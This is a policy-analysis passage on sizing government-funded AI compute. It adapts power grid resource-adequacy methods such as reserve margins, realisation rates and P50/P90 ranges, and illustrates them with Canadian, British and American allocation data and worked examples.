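# Forecasting National AI Compute Demand with Power Grid Planning Methods

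## What public compute is and why its size is hard to choose

Public compute is computing power that a government owns, rents or pays for and makes available to chosen users, most often university researchers and small companies. Britain, the United States, the European Union, India and China all have such programmes, and artificial intelligence has become a main reason for expanding them. Each government has to decide how much to buy years before anyone uses it. Electricity planners have faced the same problem for much longer, since a power station takes years to build and nobody knows exactly how much electricity people will want when it opens. Many of the methods they have developed for choosing a size also work for compute, though some need changes.

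### Compute and its units

In AI, "compute" means the resources used to do calculations. Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, include the chips, the software that runs on them, and the cabling, servers and cooling equipment around them. The most important chips for AI are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed them to draw video-game images, but they also suit AI because they do many calculations at once. One of Nvidia's Blackwell chips costs $30,000 to $40,000, according to *Compute*, a chapter of the World Bank's 2025 report on digital progress.

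AI uses these chips for two kinds of work, training and inference. An AI model is essentially a large set of numbers, called weights. Training finds good values for the weights by repeatedly running examples through the model and adjusting them. Inference means running the finished model on something new, as when a chatbot answers a question. According to the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), one training run takes much more computing than one answer, but inference usually takes more over a system's life, because developers train a model a few times and users then run it constantly. Training also tends to need a large central machine, while some inference can run on a phone. A thousand people who build models therefore place very different demands on a public facility than a thousand people who use them.

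Both kinds of work are measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. Ten thousand GPU-hours might mean a thousand chips for ten hours or ten chips for six weeks, and a planner has to know which, because only a large machine can supply a thousand chips at once. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, offers newcomers to its AI supercomputers up to 10,000 GPU-hours through a route named Gateway and up to 20,000 through another named Rapid Access, for use within three months. Four or five chips running continuously would use up a full Gateway award, and nine would use up a full Rapid Access award. *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, describes a route for bigger projects that offered 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months, equivalent to eleven to thirty-four chips in continuous use.

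A new chip does far more work in an hour than an old one, though, so analysts convert everything to H100 equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip. A chip with twice the H100's performance counts as two and one with half counts as a half, so a thousand of each make 2,500 H100 equivalents.

Converting chips to H100 equivalents is rougher than it looks, because a chip's relative performance depends on the task. Bede, a computer shared by several universities in northern England, has some V100s, an old Nvidia chip. The University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026) recommends them as still capable, particularly at double precision, arithmetic that carries more digits than most AI work needs. A conversion ratio that suits AI training would therefore undervalue a V100 for a physicist who needs double precision. The OECD's experts had found no all-encompassing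 unit by 2023. H100 equivalents are still more useful than a raw count for adding up a country's chips.

### Owned, rented and subsidised capacity

The most visible form of public compute is a supercomputer that the state pays for. Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) began with two, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge, although the government's current guidance, *AI Research Resource*, lists Zenith as the Cambridge machine. Isambard-AI alone cost £225 million (Olson 2026, *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*). Under UKRI rules, businesses of any size, charities, universities and National Health Service bodies may apply through the Gateway route. Universities are the heaviest users, and the consultancy London Economics counted 414 projects from 43 of them in an evaluation (Salmon 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's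 compute needs*).

The European Union owns machines jointly with its members through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. Half the public money comes from the EU budget and half from the participating states. According to *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024), EuroHPC also splits access in half, reserving one half of the capacity for researchers based in the EU and letting member states allocate the rest.

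Governments can also rent compute. govdiff (2026), a site that logs edits to British government web pages, shows that AIRR added a call for access to cloud computing (a commercial provider's machines, used over the internet) on 17 July 2026. A year earlier, the trade body techUK had described the purpose of the cloud access as flexible, on-demand capacity alongside AIRR's own supercomputers. The American programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), uses both public and private providers, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) is setting up a centre to coordinate them. NAIRR is open to researchers, educators, students and innovators, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, a guide for staff at the University of California, Riverside, lists what they can get for free, from training jobs on hundreds of GPUs to credits for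 using commercial models.

Governments can also give users vouchers to buy compute themselves. The World Bank reports that South Korea's AI Computing Cloud Voucher gave start-ups up to $33,000 of credit on local cloud platforms, and that several Chinese cities have promised AI start-ups vouchers worth $140,000 to $280,000. India's national AI programme also has vouchers.

When choosing a size, the main difference between these forms is how quickly a government can revise its decision. An owned machine remains for years whatever happens to demand, and its capacity cannot grow to meet a sudden peak. Rented capacity can grow, but the World Bank warns that it becomes costly at very large scale over long periods. A voucher budget can change every year, but vouchers only buy time on chips that others have already installed, so they do not relieve a general shortage. Governments also have reasons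 other than cost to own machines. Olson recalls that in June 2026 the White House briefly barred foreigners from two advanced models made by the American company Anthropic. The order did not cover rented chips, but this sort of event can make a minister want a machine at home.

### Committing money before the demand exists

In 2025 the UK government promised more than £1 billion to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030, and up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. EPCC (2026), the supercomputing centre at the University of Edinburgh, was still working on the procurement in autumn 2026 and expects the service to start in the first quarter of 2028. The lead time, from the decision to buy to first use, would then be about two and a half years. The government cancelled its investment in an earlier plan for an exascale machine, one that does a quintillion calculations a second.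 Davies and Vipra put that investment at around £900 million.

What users will want by the time such a machine opens is very uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, publishes two growth rates for the supply of AI chips. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The computing power of the new chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. These rates measure different things, and neither measures demand, but suppose a planner used them as two guesses at how fast demand for a public machine will grow. Over three years, demand would rise about 16-fold at the lower rate and 36-fold at the higher one, so two guesses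 that look fairly close in any single year would lead to one machine more than twice the size of the other.

Demand could also outrun both. In the forecast that the British government commissioned, the country's use rises about thirtyfold by 2031. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than the supply of chips to produce them. Demand could instead stall, at least for a particular public machine. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that better techniques can substantially cut the cost of training an advanced model, and users may move to commercial clouds if the public machine is slow or awkward to use.

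Buying too little compute leaves approved projects in a queue. Salmon reports that AIRR had enough capacity for its users during the period London Economics studied, but the consultants added that "demand indicators are starting to already appear constrained by system capacity", with further allocations to start-ups on the way.

Buying too much leaves expensive chips idle. In the survey for VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 81 per cent of the organisations running AI in production estimated that the GPUs they used sat idle at least half the time. A research centre with a queue of applicants may use chips quite differently, but the figure suggests that overbuying is a common mistake. At the World Bank's prices, 4,000 GPUs cost $120 million to $160 million, excluding the building, power and staff, and they lose value about as fast when idle as when in use.

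### How grid planners choose a size

Grid planners aim for resource adequacy, which means having enough capacity to meet demand to a stated standard, with allowance for breakdowns and forecast errors. Capacity is the most that a system can deliver at one time. A power station's capacity is measured in megawatts, and the electricity it produces over a day or a year is measured in megawatt-hours. Similarly, a computing cluster's capacity can be measured in GPUs and its output in GPU-hours. A cluster of 4,000 GPUs could deliver about 35 million GPU-hours a year if every chip ran continuously.

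The simplest measure of safety is the reserve margin, which is the capacity above expected peak demand as a percentage of that demand. Take an imaginary public cluster of four blocks, each with 1,000 GPUs, whose operator expects users to want 3,200 GPUs at the busiest time:

(4,000 − 3,200) ÷ 3,200 = 25 per cent

If one block fails, the cluster has 3,000 GPUs left, 200 fewer than it needs. A cluster of forty 100-GPU blocks has the same reserve margin but could lose a block without making anyone wait. The reserve margin is convenient but a poor guide to the chance of a shortage, which depends on how the cluster can fail and how far actual demand differs from 3,200 GPUs.

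Planners deal with this in five main steps. Most of the detail below follows *Resource Adequacy Planning*, a summary by the Quebec climate research consortium Ouranos that draws heavily on the practice of Ontario's grid operator.

1. Measure demand. Planners collect records of how much electricity customers use and how that use varies with the weather.
2. Forecast it. They run the forecast through many years of real or simulated weather, which gives a spread of possible peaks instead of a single line.
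3. Calculate the risk of shortage. A computer model simulates the system many times over, with power stations breaking down at random, and counts how often supply falls short, for how long and by how much.
4. Set a standard. The planners, or their regulator, fix the amount of expected shortage that they will accept.
5. Buy capacity. Comparing the calculated risk with the standard shows how much the system lacks or has to spare, and when. A separate exercise, capacity expansion modelling, looks for the cheapest way to fill a gap.

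All of this is established practice in electricity. For compute, governments have started measuring and forecasting. In 2023 the OECD found that no country had enough data on its AI compute or a targeted plan for it. It proposed that governments measure present supply and demand, estimate future supply and demand, and then keep monitoring both, which covers roughly the first two steps. No government appears to have carried out all five, and the steps of calculating risk and setting a standard are adapted from power planning. Shortage also has to be defined differently for compute, because a cluster that runs short makes jobs wait, whereas a grid that runs short cuts off customers. A workable definition is approved work that does not run within the promised waiting time. To use it, the operator has to commit to a waiting time.

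Compute differs from electricity in four ways that could make grid planning methods less suitable for it. First, much of the work can wait. Google has shown that it can shift or limit machine-learning jobs when the grid is under stress, according to Electric Insights' *Britain’s AI ambitions depend on the grid*, so a busy hour need not mean a shortage. Second, a country can buy compute from abroad over an internet connection, whereas importing electricity takes a power line to a neighbour, so the national supply of compute is harder to define. Third, chips age in years rather than the decades that power stations take, so on Bede the newer chips have too many users while the V100s have spare capacity. Fourth, supply creates demand, because a new machine attracts people who would not otherwise have asked for time, as UKRI intends when it keeps a route open for first-time users.

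## Measuring the demand that exists now

A power company can measure demand well by reading its customers' meters, because nearly everyone who wants electricity gets it. A computing centre's logs are a much weaker record of demand, because they omit researchers whom the centre turned down or who never applied. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024), few national leaders had the right information on the compute their countries owned, let alone on what they would need.

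### User groups and records

A planner can start by listing user groups, because they request different amounts of compute and use different shares of what they are awarded. A national programme's list would usually include academics, start-ups and other small firms, public services such as hospitals, and AI safety researchers. The number of projects is a poor measure of demand because projects vary so much in size. In one call for Isambard-AI, UKRI let each project request between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours. The upper limit is 140 times the size of UKRI's Gateway award for newcomers.

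For each group, the planner needs records of what people requested, what they received, how long they waited and how much of their award they used.

Users wait first for a decision on their application and then for each job to start. According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* in 2024, applicants who applied by the 15th of a month typically got an answer by the end of the following month. An applicant could therefore wait six weeks, and one who missed the cut-off by a day could wait nearly eleven. The programme later added small starter awards, which it makes within two weeks, according to the NAIRR Pilot (2025). Operators should record the wait for jobs to start separately for each size of job. Short jobs that need few processors fit into gaps in the schedule and generally start much sooner, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025), which runs the country's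 shared research computers.

Use of the chips also needs more than one number. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, an October 2026 account of how the American AI institute runs its own machines, starts with availability, meaning how often the hardware is healthy and ready for work. Next comes occupancy, the share of that available time in which jobs hold the chips. A job can also hold a chip and barely use it. Suppose the four-block cluster of 4,000 GPUs has 95 per cent availability and 85 per cent occupancy, and jobs use 60 per cent of the chip time they hold:

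0.95 × 0.85 × 0.60 = 48 per cent

An operator that published only occupancy would report this cluster as 85 per cent full, even though more than half of its potential output is wasted.

A national baseline must also include people who compute outside national facilities. The consultancy Technopolis surveyed British users for the government. Salmon reports that almost half of them used local or private clusters, while industry relied heavily on commercial clouds. National facilities supplied just under a third of academic usage and about 15 per cent of the country's advanced compute demand. Technopolis warned that its invitations had probably reached too many existing users of national machines, which would make both shares too high.

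The 15 per cent is also hard to reconcile with another Technopolis estimate, that Britain currently uses 33 to 40 billion H100 GPU-hours a year. Fifteen per cent of the lower figure is about 5 billion hours, which would take some 565,000 H100s running day and night. At £36,000 each, the highest H100 price the British government quotes, the £225 million spent on Isambard-AI would buy about 6,000. The 15 per cent probably describes the mix of facilities that respondents reported using, and a planner who multiplied it by total GPU-hours would greatly overstate public supply.

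### Published requests and awards

The usual headline number is oversubscription, the amount of compute requested divided by the amount available. Britain's best-known figure comes from the science and technology department, DSIT (2025), which wrote that UKRI's AI cluster was "oversubscribed by 350%" in the previous year. DSIT did not define the figure. If the cluster had 1 million GPU-hours available, applicants may have asked for 3.5 million, which is 350 per cent of the supply, or 4.5 million, which is 350 per cent more than the supply. Granting every request would require another 2.5 million hours in the first case and 3.5 million in the second. DSIT also did not say whether UKRI had counted hours or applications.

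More recent British evidence is mixed. The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*, published in July 2026, reports that Isambard-AI had around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, and that every call for access was oversubscribed. Yet London Economics judged that AIRR had enough capacity during the period it studied. The periods differ, but both findings could be true even for the same months, because applicants can request more than the fixed number of hours a call offers while earlier winners leave part of their awards unused.

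Canada publishes much better data. Each year the Alliance holds a competition for large awards and reports the capacity, requests and awards together. It measures GPUs in reference GPU units (RGUs), which weight each chip by its performance, as H100 equivalents do. An RGU-year is one unit for a year. It measures ordinary processors (CPUs) in core-years.

| Canadian competition | Capacity | Requested | Awarded | Requested ÷ capacity |
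|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs, 2024 (RGU-years) | 6,164 | 23,990 | 5,022 | 3.9 |
| GPUs, 2025 (RGU-years) | 19,475 | 43,862 | 13,673 | 2.3 |
| CPUs, 2024 (core-years) | 232,560 | 444,810 | 189,102 | 1.9 |
| CPUs, 2025 (core-years) | 700,192 | 491,353 | 416,260 | 0.7 |

In 2025, the Alliance granted 31 per cent of the GPU time that applicants requested, which took up only 70 per cent of its GPU capacity. Any researcher with an account can use the rest, without guaranteed access, so some applicants will still have run work that did not receive an allocation. Demand relative to capacity also varied widely between clusters. Applicants requested 4.6 times the GPU capacity of the Narval cluster but only 1.3 times that of Trillium, where the Alliance allocated less than half of the GPUs. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC Annual Reports* page also lists the 2026 results, so a planner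 can check whether these patterns lasted.

Australia's 2026 round had a similar ratio. Researchers submitted 245 applications for more than 2.2 billion compute hours, nearly three times the amount on offer, according to Pawsey's *Record Demand Highlights Australia’s Growing Need for Supercomputing Power*. That amount was one scheme's yearly share of two national supercomputers, so the ratio would be lower if measured against the machines' full capacity. The scheme also serves all of computational science, not just AI.

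American figures are harder to use. INCITE, which awards time on the Department of Energy's largest research machines, received 143 proposals for its 2026 round. They requested more than 141 million node-hours across three systems, according to OLCF (2026), the Oak Ridge computing centre that hosts one of them. A node is a single server, usually with several GPUs. To calculate the ratio of requested to available computing time, a planner would need the node-hours on offer in the same round and the number of GPUs per node in each machine. No comparable total appears to be public for NAIRR, the programme most directly aimed at AI. The number of researchers who rely on shared computing is rising rapidly and outpacing public investment, according to the National Academies' *Future Directions for NSF's Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*. In Europe, EuroHPC and its member states each allocate a share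 of the joint machines, so a European baseline would have to combine the EU's calls with the national ones.

### Why requests differ from demand

Applicants often ask for more than they will use. The Alliance found that they struggle to estimate their GPU needs, which "in most cases are over-requested (and underutilized)". Some of this is unintentional, since a team that has never run a model on a large machine cannot easily know how long it will take. Applying also takes little money or effort. The UK government advertises AIRR access as free, and a full NAIRR request takes a proposal of up to three pages, with no upper limit on the amount when the programme started.

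Rationing gives applicants a further reason to inflate their requests. A Canadian team that needs 100 units and expects to receive the average 31 per cent of its request would have to ask for about 320. If every team did this, requests would rise each time awards shrank, even if nobody needed more compute. As a check, the Alliance's technical staff review how much compute each project requires, but they still have to judge from what the applicants have written.

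People may also request the same compute from more than one programme. Nexus, a supercomputer that Georgia Tech opened in October 2026, will allocate at least 90 per cent of its capacity through a national peer-reviewed process and will also contribute to NAIRR (Georgia Tech, 2026). An American team with one project could apply through that process, to NAIRR and to INCITE, and each programme would count the full request. The NAIRR Pilot advises applicants to pick a single machine unless their project needs several, but they can still apply to other programmes.

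Other effects make requests too low. One is suppressed demand, which is work that people would run if they had the compute but never request compute for. DSIT's example is RETFound, an AI model that detects eye disease from retinal scans. Its developers, at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital, trained it on 1.6 million images using 8 to 16 GPUs for a month, or roughly 6,000 to 12,000 GPU-hours. To fit the computers they had, they shrank each image from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 128 by 128, about a sixtieth as many pixels. A log of the project would show the GPU-hours they used but not the compute needed for the version they would have preferred to train. DSIT attributes the compromise partly to the need to store patient data securely, so a bigger public machine without secure storage might not have helped.

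Application rules can also hide demand. In 2024, the Alliance raised the minimum request size, mainly to reduce the number of applications. Applications fell from 707 to 670, though nothing suggests that Canadian researchers needed less compute that year. Some fields are also only beginning to use AI. According to Salmon, Technopolis found that research involving AI grew faster in the arts and humanities than in any other discipline, by more than 200 per cent over five years. Mentions of AI in papers are a loose guide to GPU use, and a field that starts from very little can grow quickly without needing much compute. Still, a baseline built only from past applicants would miss almost all of these researchers.

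### Whether free compute always has a queue

A sceptic in a finance ministry might object that none of this measurement matters. If compute is free to users, they will find uses for any amount of it, so there will be a queue however much the country buys, and a queue is not a reason to buy more.

The Canadian figures are a rough test of this, because both CPU and GPU capacity roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025. CPU requests rose by only 10 per cent. Applicants requested almost twice the available CPU time in 2024, but less than the Alliance could supply in 2025. Demand for free CPU time therefore did have a limit, and a government could afford to meet it. GPU requests nearly doubled, which fits the sceptic's view better, but capacity grew faster, and oversubscription fell from 3.9 to 2.3.

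One year of data cannot separate the GPU requests that the new machines attracted from those that would have come anyway as more researchers took up AI. The Alliance notes that demand for GPUs for AI has increased considerably. The quality of the applications also suggests that most of the work in the queues is worth doing. Expert reviewers gave the 2025 applications an average score of 3.9 out of 5, and the Alliance set the cut-off for a CPU award at 2.1. Reviewers also consider whether the resources requested suit the project, yet the Alliance found that applicants had overestimated their GPU needs in most cases.

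A queue alone cannot justify a purchase, because a planner also has to know how much of the queue would turn into real use. Electricity companies now face this problem with data centres.

### Speculative requests on the power grid

A company that wants to connect a large data centre to the grid applies to the local utility and joins a list called the interconnection queue. Utilities use the queue to forecast demand, but many applicants never build. Some lose their financing, and others apply to several utilities and withdraw from the slower or more expensive ones. St. John, in *Utilities are flying blind on data center demand. That's a big problem*, quotes the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey on developers who may approach five or more utilities about a single data centre. If all five plan for it, together they will build far too much capacity.

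The utility AEP Ohio tightened its terms for data centres in 2025. Its data centre queue then fell from 30 gigawatts to 13, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*. The 17-gigawatt drop is about equal to the capacity of all the power plants in Oregon.

AEP Ohio and state regulators proposed such rules in October 2024. Data centres would sign up for twelve years and pay each month for at least 85 per cent of the energy they had said they needed, even if they used less. Applicants would have to disclose more about their finances, and those that backed out would owe an exit fee. Google, Meta, Microsoft and others made a counterproposal that kept minimum payments but loosened some of the other requirements.

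Some of the 17 gigawatts that left the queue may have been real projects whose developers disliked the terms or moved to another state. The remaining 13 gigawatts are also uncertain, since a developer can pay its fees and still run into trouble. But the fall does show that more than half of the capacity in a queue can depend on the price of staying in it.

Utilities have had a reason to take large requests for power at face value, because in most of the United States they earn a guaranteed profit on the plants and lines they build. A computing centre seeking funding for its next machine has a similar reason to publicise oversubscription. An independent body should check the figures from both.

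### Ways to improve the record

Some of the remedies used for the power grid also apply to compute, with changes. Deposits screen out speculative applicants, but a cash deposit on free compute would fall hardest on students and small charities, the users public programmes are meant to serve. A commitment to use a certain number of hours would be fairer. An operator could require a team to use a set share of its award by a fixed date, take back the unused hours and count the shortfall against the team's next application. This would adapt the take-or-pay rule, under which utilities charge customers for power they promised to use but did not.

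In Canada, following up on past awards is already established practice, and evidence of previous GPU use helps decide the size of an award. This works badly for newcomers with no history, so the Digital Research Alliance of Canada encourages researchers to start using GPUs before they apply, and its *RAC application guide* recommends that first-time applicants consult its staff. Operators should also watch for teams running pointless jobs to use up their current award, which they may do if they fear losing the next one.

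To identify duplicate requests, programmes need a shared register in which they all record a given project under the same number. In the United States, this register could be kept at the operations centre that NSF launched in September 2026 to widen access to AI resources (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*).

To find suppressed demand, a government has to survey people who have not applied. Technopolis's survey shows why the sample matters, since invitations sent through national facilities mostly reach existing users. A better sample would come from a list unrelated to compute, such as everyone who holds a public research grant or every small firm of a certain type. Questions about specific events, such as whether researchers shrank a dataset or dropped an experiment in the past year because they lacked compute, should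 give more reliable answers than questions about how many GPU-hours they would like.

### From requests to expected use

St. John reports that utilities have begun to assign probabilities to projects at different stages of development. The equivalent for compute is a realisation rate, the share of requested capacity that users consume once they have it. Operators can calculate it from their own logs, but a team that asked for 300 GPU-hours, received 100 and used them all has not shown that it would have used 300. The best evidence comes from teams that received everything they asked for, although these teams may be unusually well organised, which would make the rate too high for everyone else.

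This example uses the four-block cluster, which can deliver about 35 million GPU-hours a year. The numbers below are invented, and the third column leaves out requests that applicants also made elsewhere.

| User group | Requested (million GPU-hours) | Without duplicates | Realisation rate | Expected use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 34 | 30 | 50% | 15.0 |
| Start-ups and small firms | 12 | 8 | 40% | 3.2 |
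| Public services | 3 | 3 | 60% | 1.8 |
| Safety researchers | 4 | 3 | 60% | 1.8 |
| Total | 53 | 44 | | 21.8 |

Expected use is only 62 per cent of capacity, even though requests come to 1.5 times capacity and the operator could truthfully call the cluster oversubscribed. That use, 21.8 million GPU-hours, would keep about 2,490 GPUs busy if spread evenly over the year. If use at the busiest times runs 30 per cent above that average, the peak is about 3,200 GPUs, the figure used to calculate the cluster's 25 per cent reserve margin.

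Suppose a survey of non-applicants finds another 4 million GPU-hours of work that people would actually run. The peak then rises to about 3,800 GPUs, and the margin shrinks to about 4 per cent.

The realisation rates matter even more. If academics used 70 per cent of their requests instead of 50, the peak would be about 4,100 GPUs, more than the cluster has, even without the survey's extra work. At 30 per cent it would be about 2,300, and one of the four blocks would be unnecessary. A 20-point rise in the start-ups' rate would add only about 240 GPUs to the peak. An operator with limited time should therefore measure the academics' rate first, and include the whole range from 2,300 to 4,100 GPUs in its forecast until then.

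## Forecasting demand as a range

Even today, the four-block cluster's demand in the busiest hours is uncertain, at 2,300 to 4,100 GPUs. A planner also has to estimate demand in the year when new chips could come online. The usual methods are to extend a trend, add up demand from each use, or write scenarios. The planner can then assign probabilities to the results to produce a range. Power companies use all of these methods and have still sometimes made large errors, so a single precise forecast of compute demand deserves suspicion.

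### Extending a trend

A trend forecast takes a past growth rate and continues it:

future demand = present demand × (yearly growth)ⁿ, where n is the number of years

In July 2026, the New York Times projected that the world's data centres would hold about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028. It started from about 20 million chips and assumed that the number would double roughly every nine months (quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, 2026).

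This method needs very little data, and it can stay accurate for years. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the biggest cloud companies' capital spending had quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, in line with Epoch's earlier projection.

The result depends heavily on the starting year, however. Epoch AI's two growth rates for AI chips, 3.3-fold and 2.5-fold a year, both come from quarterly sales, but Emberson measured the higher rate from 2022, while the lower one starts in 2024. According to Epoch AI, sales grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the launch of ChatGPT. A planner who extends the higher rate is in effect assuming that such surges will recur.

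A new public machine also has little history from which to project a trend. Isambard-AI had completed only one year of full service by the summer of 2026, and a growth rate requires at least two annual figures.

### Building up from uses

The alternative is to work out what people will do with the compute:

demand = users × tasks per user × compute per task ÷ efficiency gain

The efficiency gain is the factor by which better methods cut the GPU-hours needed for the same task. If the planner measures demand in hours on one fixed type of chip, faster chips change only the supply side.

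The academics on the four-block cluster use about 15 million GPU-hours a year, which could be 1,500 users each running 20 tasks of 500 GPU-hours. Suppose that in three years there are 3,000 users, each running 30 tasks, and that a typical task would take 1,500 GPU-hours with today's methods. Demand would then be 135 million GPU-hours if methods didn't improve. If methods become 2.5 times as efficient, demand is 54 million, or 3.6 times the present figure. It is 27 million if they become five times as efficient, and 90 million if they become only 1.5 times as efficient.

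This method lets an operator check each factor against its own logs and forecast academics and start-ups separately, but errors in the factors multiply. If all four factors are wrong by a quarter in the direction that raises demand, the forecast is about 2.4 times too high.

The efficiency gain is the hardest factor to estimate. OpenAI found that reaching the same score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, or about 1.7-fold less each year. Gains for language models have been much larger and more variable. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

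Dividing demand by 900, or even by 9, would be a mistake, because users rarely stay at a fixed level of performance. They move to better models and give them longer tasks. DSIT similarly notes that a breakthrough like DeepSeek's could reduce the compute that existing uses need but also bring in new users.

### Scenarios

A scenario is a consistent story about the future with numbers attached. It suits events that have no trend, such as an export ban on chips, and it can show which assumptions matter most. Matikainen and Chanda (2026), in *Submission to the UK government consultation*, estimated the emissions of British data centres in 2035 for three levels of electricity demand and several energy mixes. Emissions tripled from 8 to 24 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent between low and high demand, assuming a medium energy mix. They roughly doubled, from 9 to 17 million tonnes, when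 the share of gas in the data centres' own power supply rose from 20 to 95 per cent at medium demand. A planner with limited time would therefore work on the demand estimate first.

Scenarios usually come without probabilities. Matikainen and Chanda cite the International Energy Agency's finding that the highest estimate of data-centre energy demand is seven times the lowest. A minister who sees only these two estimates cannot tell how likely either is, and can choose the one that fits the budget.

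### P50 and P90

A forecast can attach probabilities to its range. Demand has a 50 per cent chance of staying at or below the P50 and a 90 per cent chance of staying at or below the P90. (Wind and solar developers use P90 the other way round, for an output they have a 90 per cent chance of exceeding.) Outsiders can check such a forecast over time, because demand should exceed a good P90 about one time in ten.

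Suppose the planner thinks demand for the four-block cluster could grow by a factor of 1.5, 2 or 3 each year, and weights each rate by how likely it seems. Today's peak demand is 3,200 GPUs.

| Yearly growth | Growth over three years | Peak in three years (GPUs) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 10,800 | 30% |
| 2 times | 8 times | 25,600 | 50% |
| 3 times | 27 times | 86,400 | 20% |

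Demand has a 30 per cent chance of being 10,800 and an 80 per cent chance of being 25,600 or less, so the P50 is 25,600. The cumulative probability passes 90 per cent only when the fastest case is included, so the P90 is 86,400. The weighted average is about 33,300, well above the P50, because the fast case raises the average much more than the slow case lowers it.

The weights are a judgement, and the P90 is very sensitive to them. If the planner gave the fastest case a weight of 5 per cent instead of 20, the P90 would drop to 25,600 GPUs. Three cases are too few, and a better range would spread the probability over the rates in between. If every rate from 1.5 to 3 were equally likely, the P50 rate would be 2.25 and the P90 rate 2.85, giving peaks of about 36,000 and 74,000 GPUs over three years.

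### Why lead time widens the range

The same three rates give a much narrower range if the chips arrive sooner.

| Lead time | At 1.5 times a year | At 2 times | At 3 times | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 years | 2.3 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 years | 3.4 | 8 | 27 | 8 |
| 4 years | 5.1 | 16 | 81 | 16 |

The ratio between the highest and lowest figures doubles with every year of waiting, because the fastest growth rate is twice the slowest. Edinburgh's supercomputer is likely to take two and a half years, by which time the highest figure would be nearly six times the lowest.

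Uncertainty about present demand widens the range further. If today's peak is between 2,300 and 4,100 GPUs, the peak in three years could be anywhere from about 7,800 to 111,000. With a procurement lead time of one year, the range would be 3,450 to 12,300. Shortening procurement is therefore likely to reduce a government's uncertainty more than a better forecasting model would.

### How McKinsey built the British forecast

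DSIT commissioned the consultancy McKinsey to project Britain's compute supply and demand up to 2035, and published the results in July 2025 in an annex to the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap*. The projections are in gigawatts (GW) of IT load, the power that the computers themselves draw. DSIT equates one gigawatt with about a million high-end GPUs.

Demand was 1.8 GW in 2024. By 2035 it reaches 7.4 GW in the low scenario, 9.6 GW in the medium one and 13.6 GW in the high one. Traditional computing, such as databases and websites, accounts for 2.4 GW in all three, so the scenarios differ only in AI demand, which ranges from 5.0 to 11.2 GW. DSIT described the work as preliminary and said it was not an agreed government forecast.

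McKinsey used a different method for each kind of demand up to 2030:

| Kind of demand | Starting point | How McKinsey reached gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses running AI | Value of automation in each industry, rates of adoption, compute needed per type of use | Spending converted at an operating cost per watt |
| Consumers running AI | Daily interactions with a language model per connected person | Multiplied by compute per interaction |
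| Training | Known training costs at companies such as OpenAI, grown at past rates | Cost converted at an operating cost per watt |
| Other work on AI chips | Forecast shipments of Nvidia chips | The part that generative AI does not explain |
| Traditional computing | Global shipments of ordinary processors | Built up from the shipments |
| Public sector | Gains from automation and research in public services, healthcare and defence | Much as for businesses |

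The consumer estimate adds up demand from different uses, and the training estimate extends a trend. The two estimates that start from shipments are weaker evidence of demand, because shipments depend on what factories can make, which limits what customers can get when chips are scarce.

The conversion from money to power is another weak point. If running a watt of computers costs a fifth less than McKinsey assumed, the same spending implies 25 per cent more demand. For years after 2030, McKinsey mostly extrapolated from global trends, so the 2035 figures contain much less information about Britain than the 2030 ones.

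In the medium scenario, AI demand grows by 27 per cent a year on average. This is much slower than the growth of chip sales, but it measures power, and chips do more computing per watt as they improve. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in 2024 and again in 2025, while its computing capacity grew around fourfold a year. If the yearly growth multiple for British computing capacity were also a third higher than for power, 27 per cent growth in power would mean computing capacity growing to about 1.7 times its size each year. That is between the slow and middle rates in the cluster example.

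The forecast's medium scenario, which has demand at 2.9 GW in 2026, can now be compared with actual capacity. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for the British parliament, put the country's capacity at about 2 GW in November 2026. If both figures are right, nearly a third of the demand is going unmet or being met abroad. Yet *Inside the reality of Britain’s data centre boom* (Alexander, 2026) found that much of today's capacity is unused. The forecast and this finding could both be right if, for instance, the empty space is unsuited to AI chips, but a planner should want an explanation before relying on the forecast's figure for 2030.

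### A gap of three gigawatts or five

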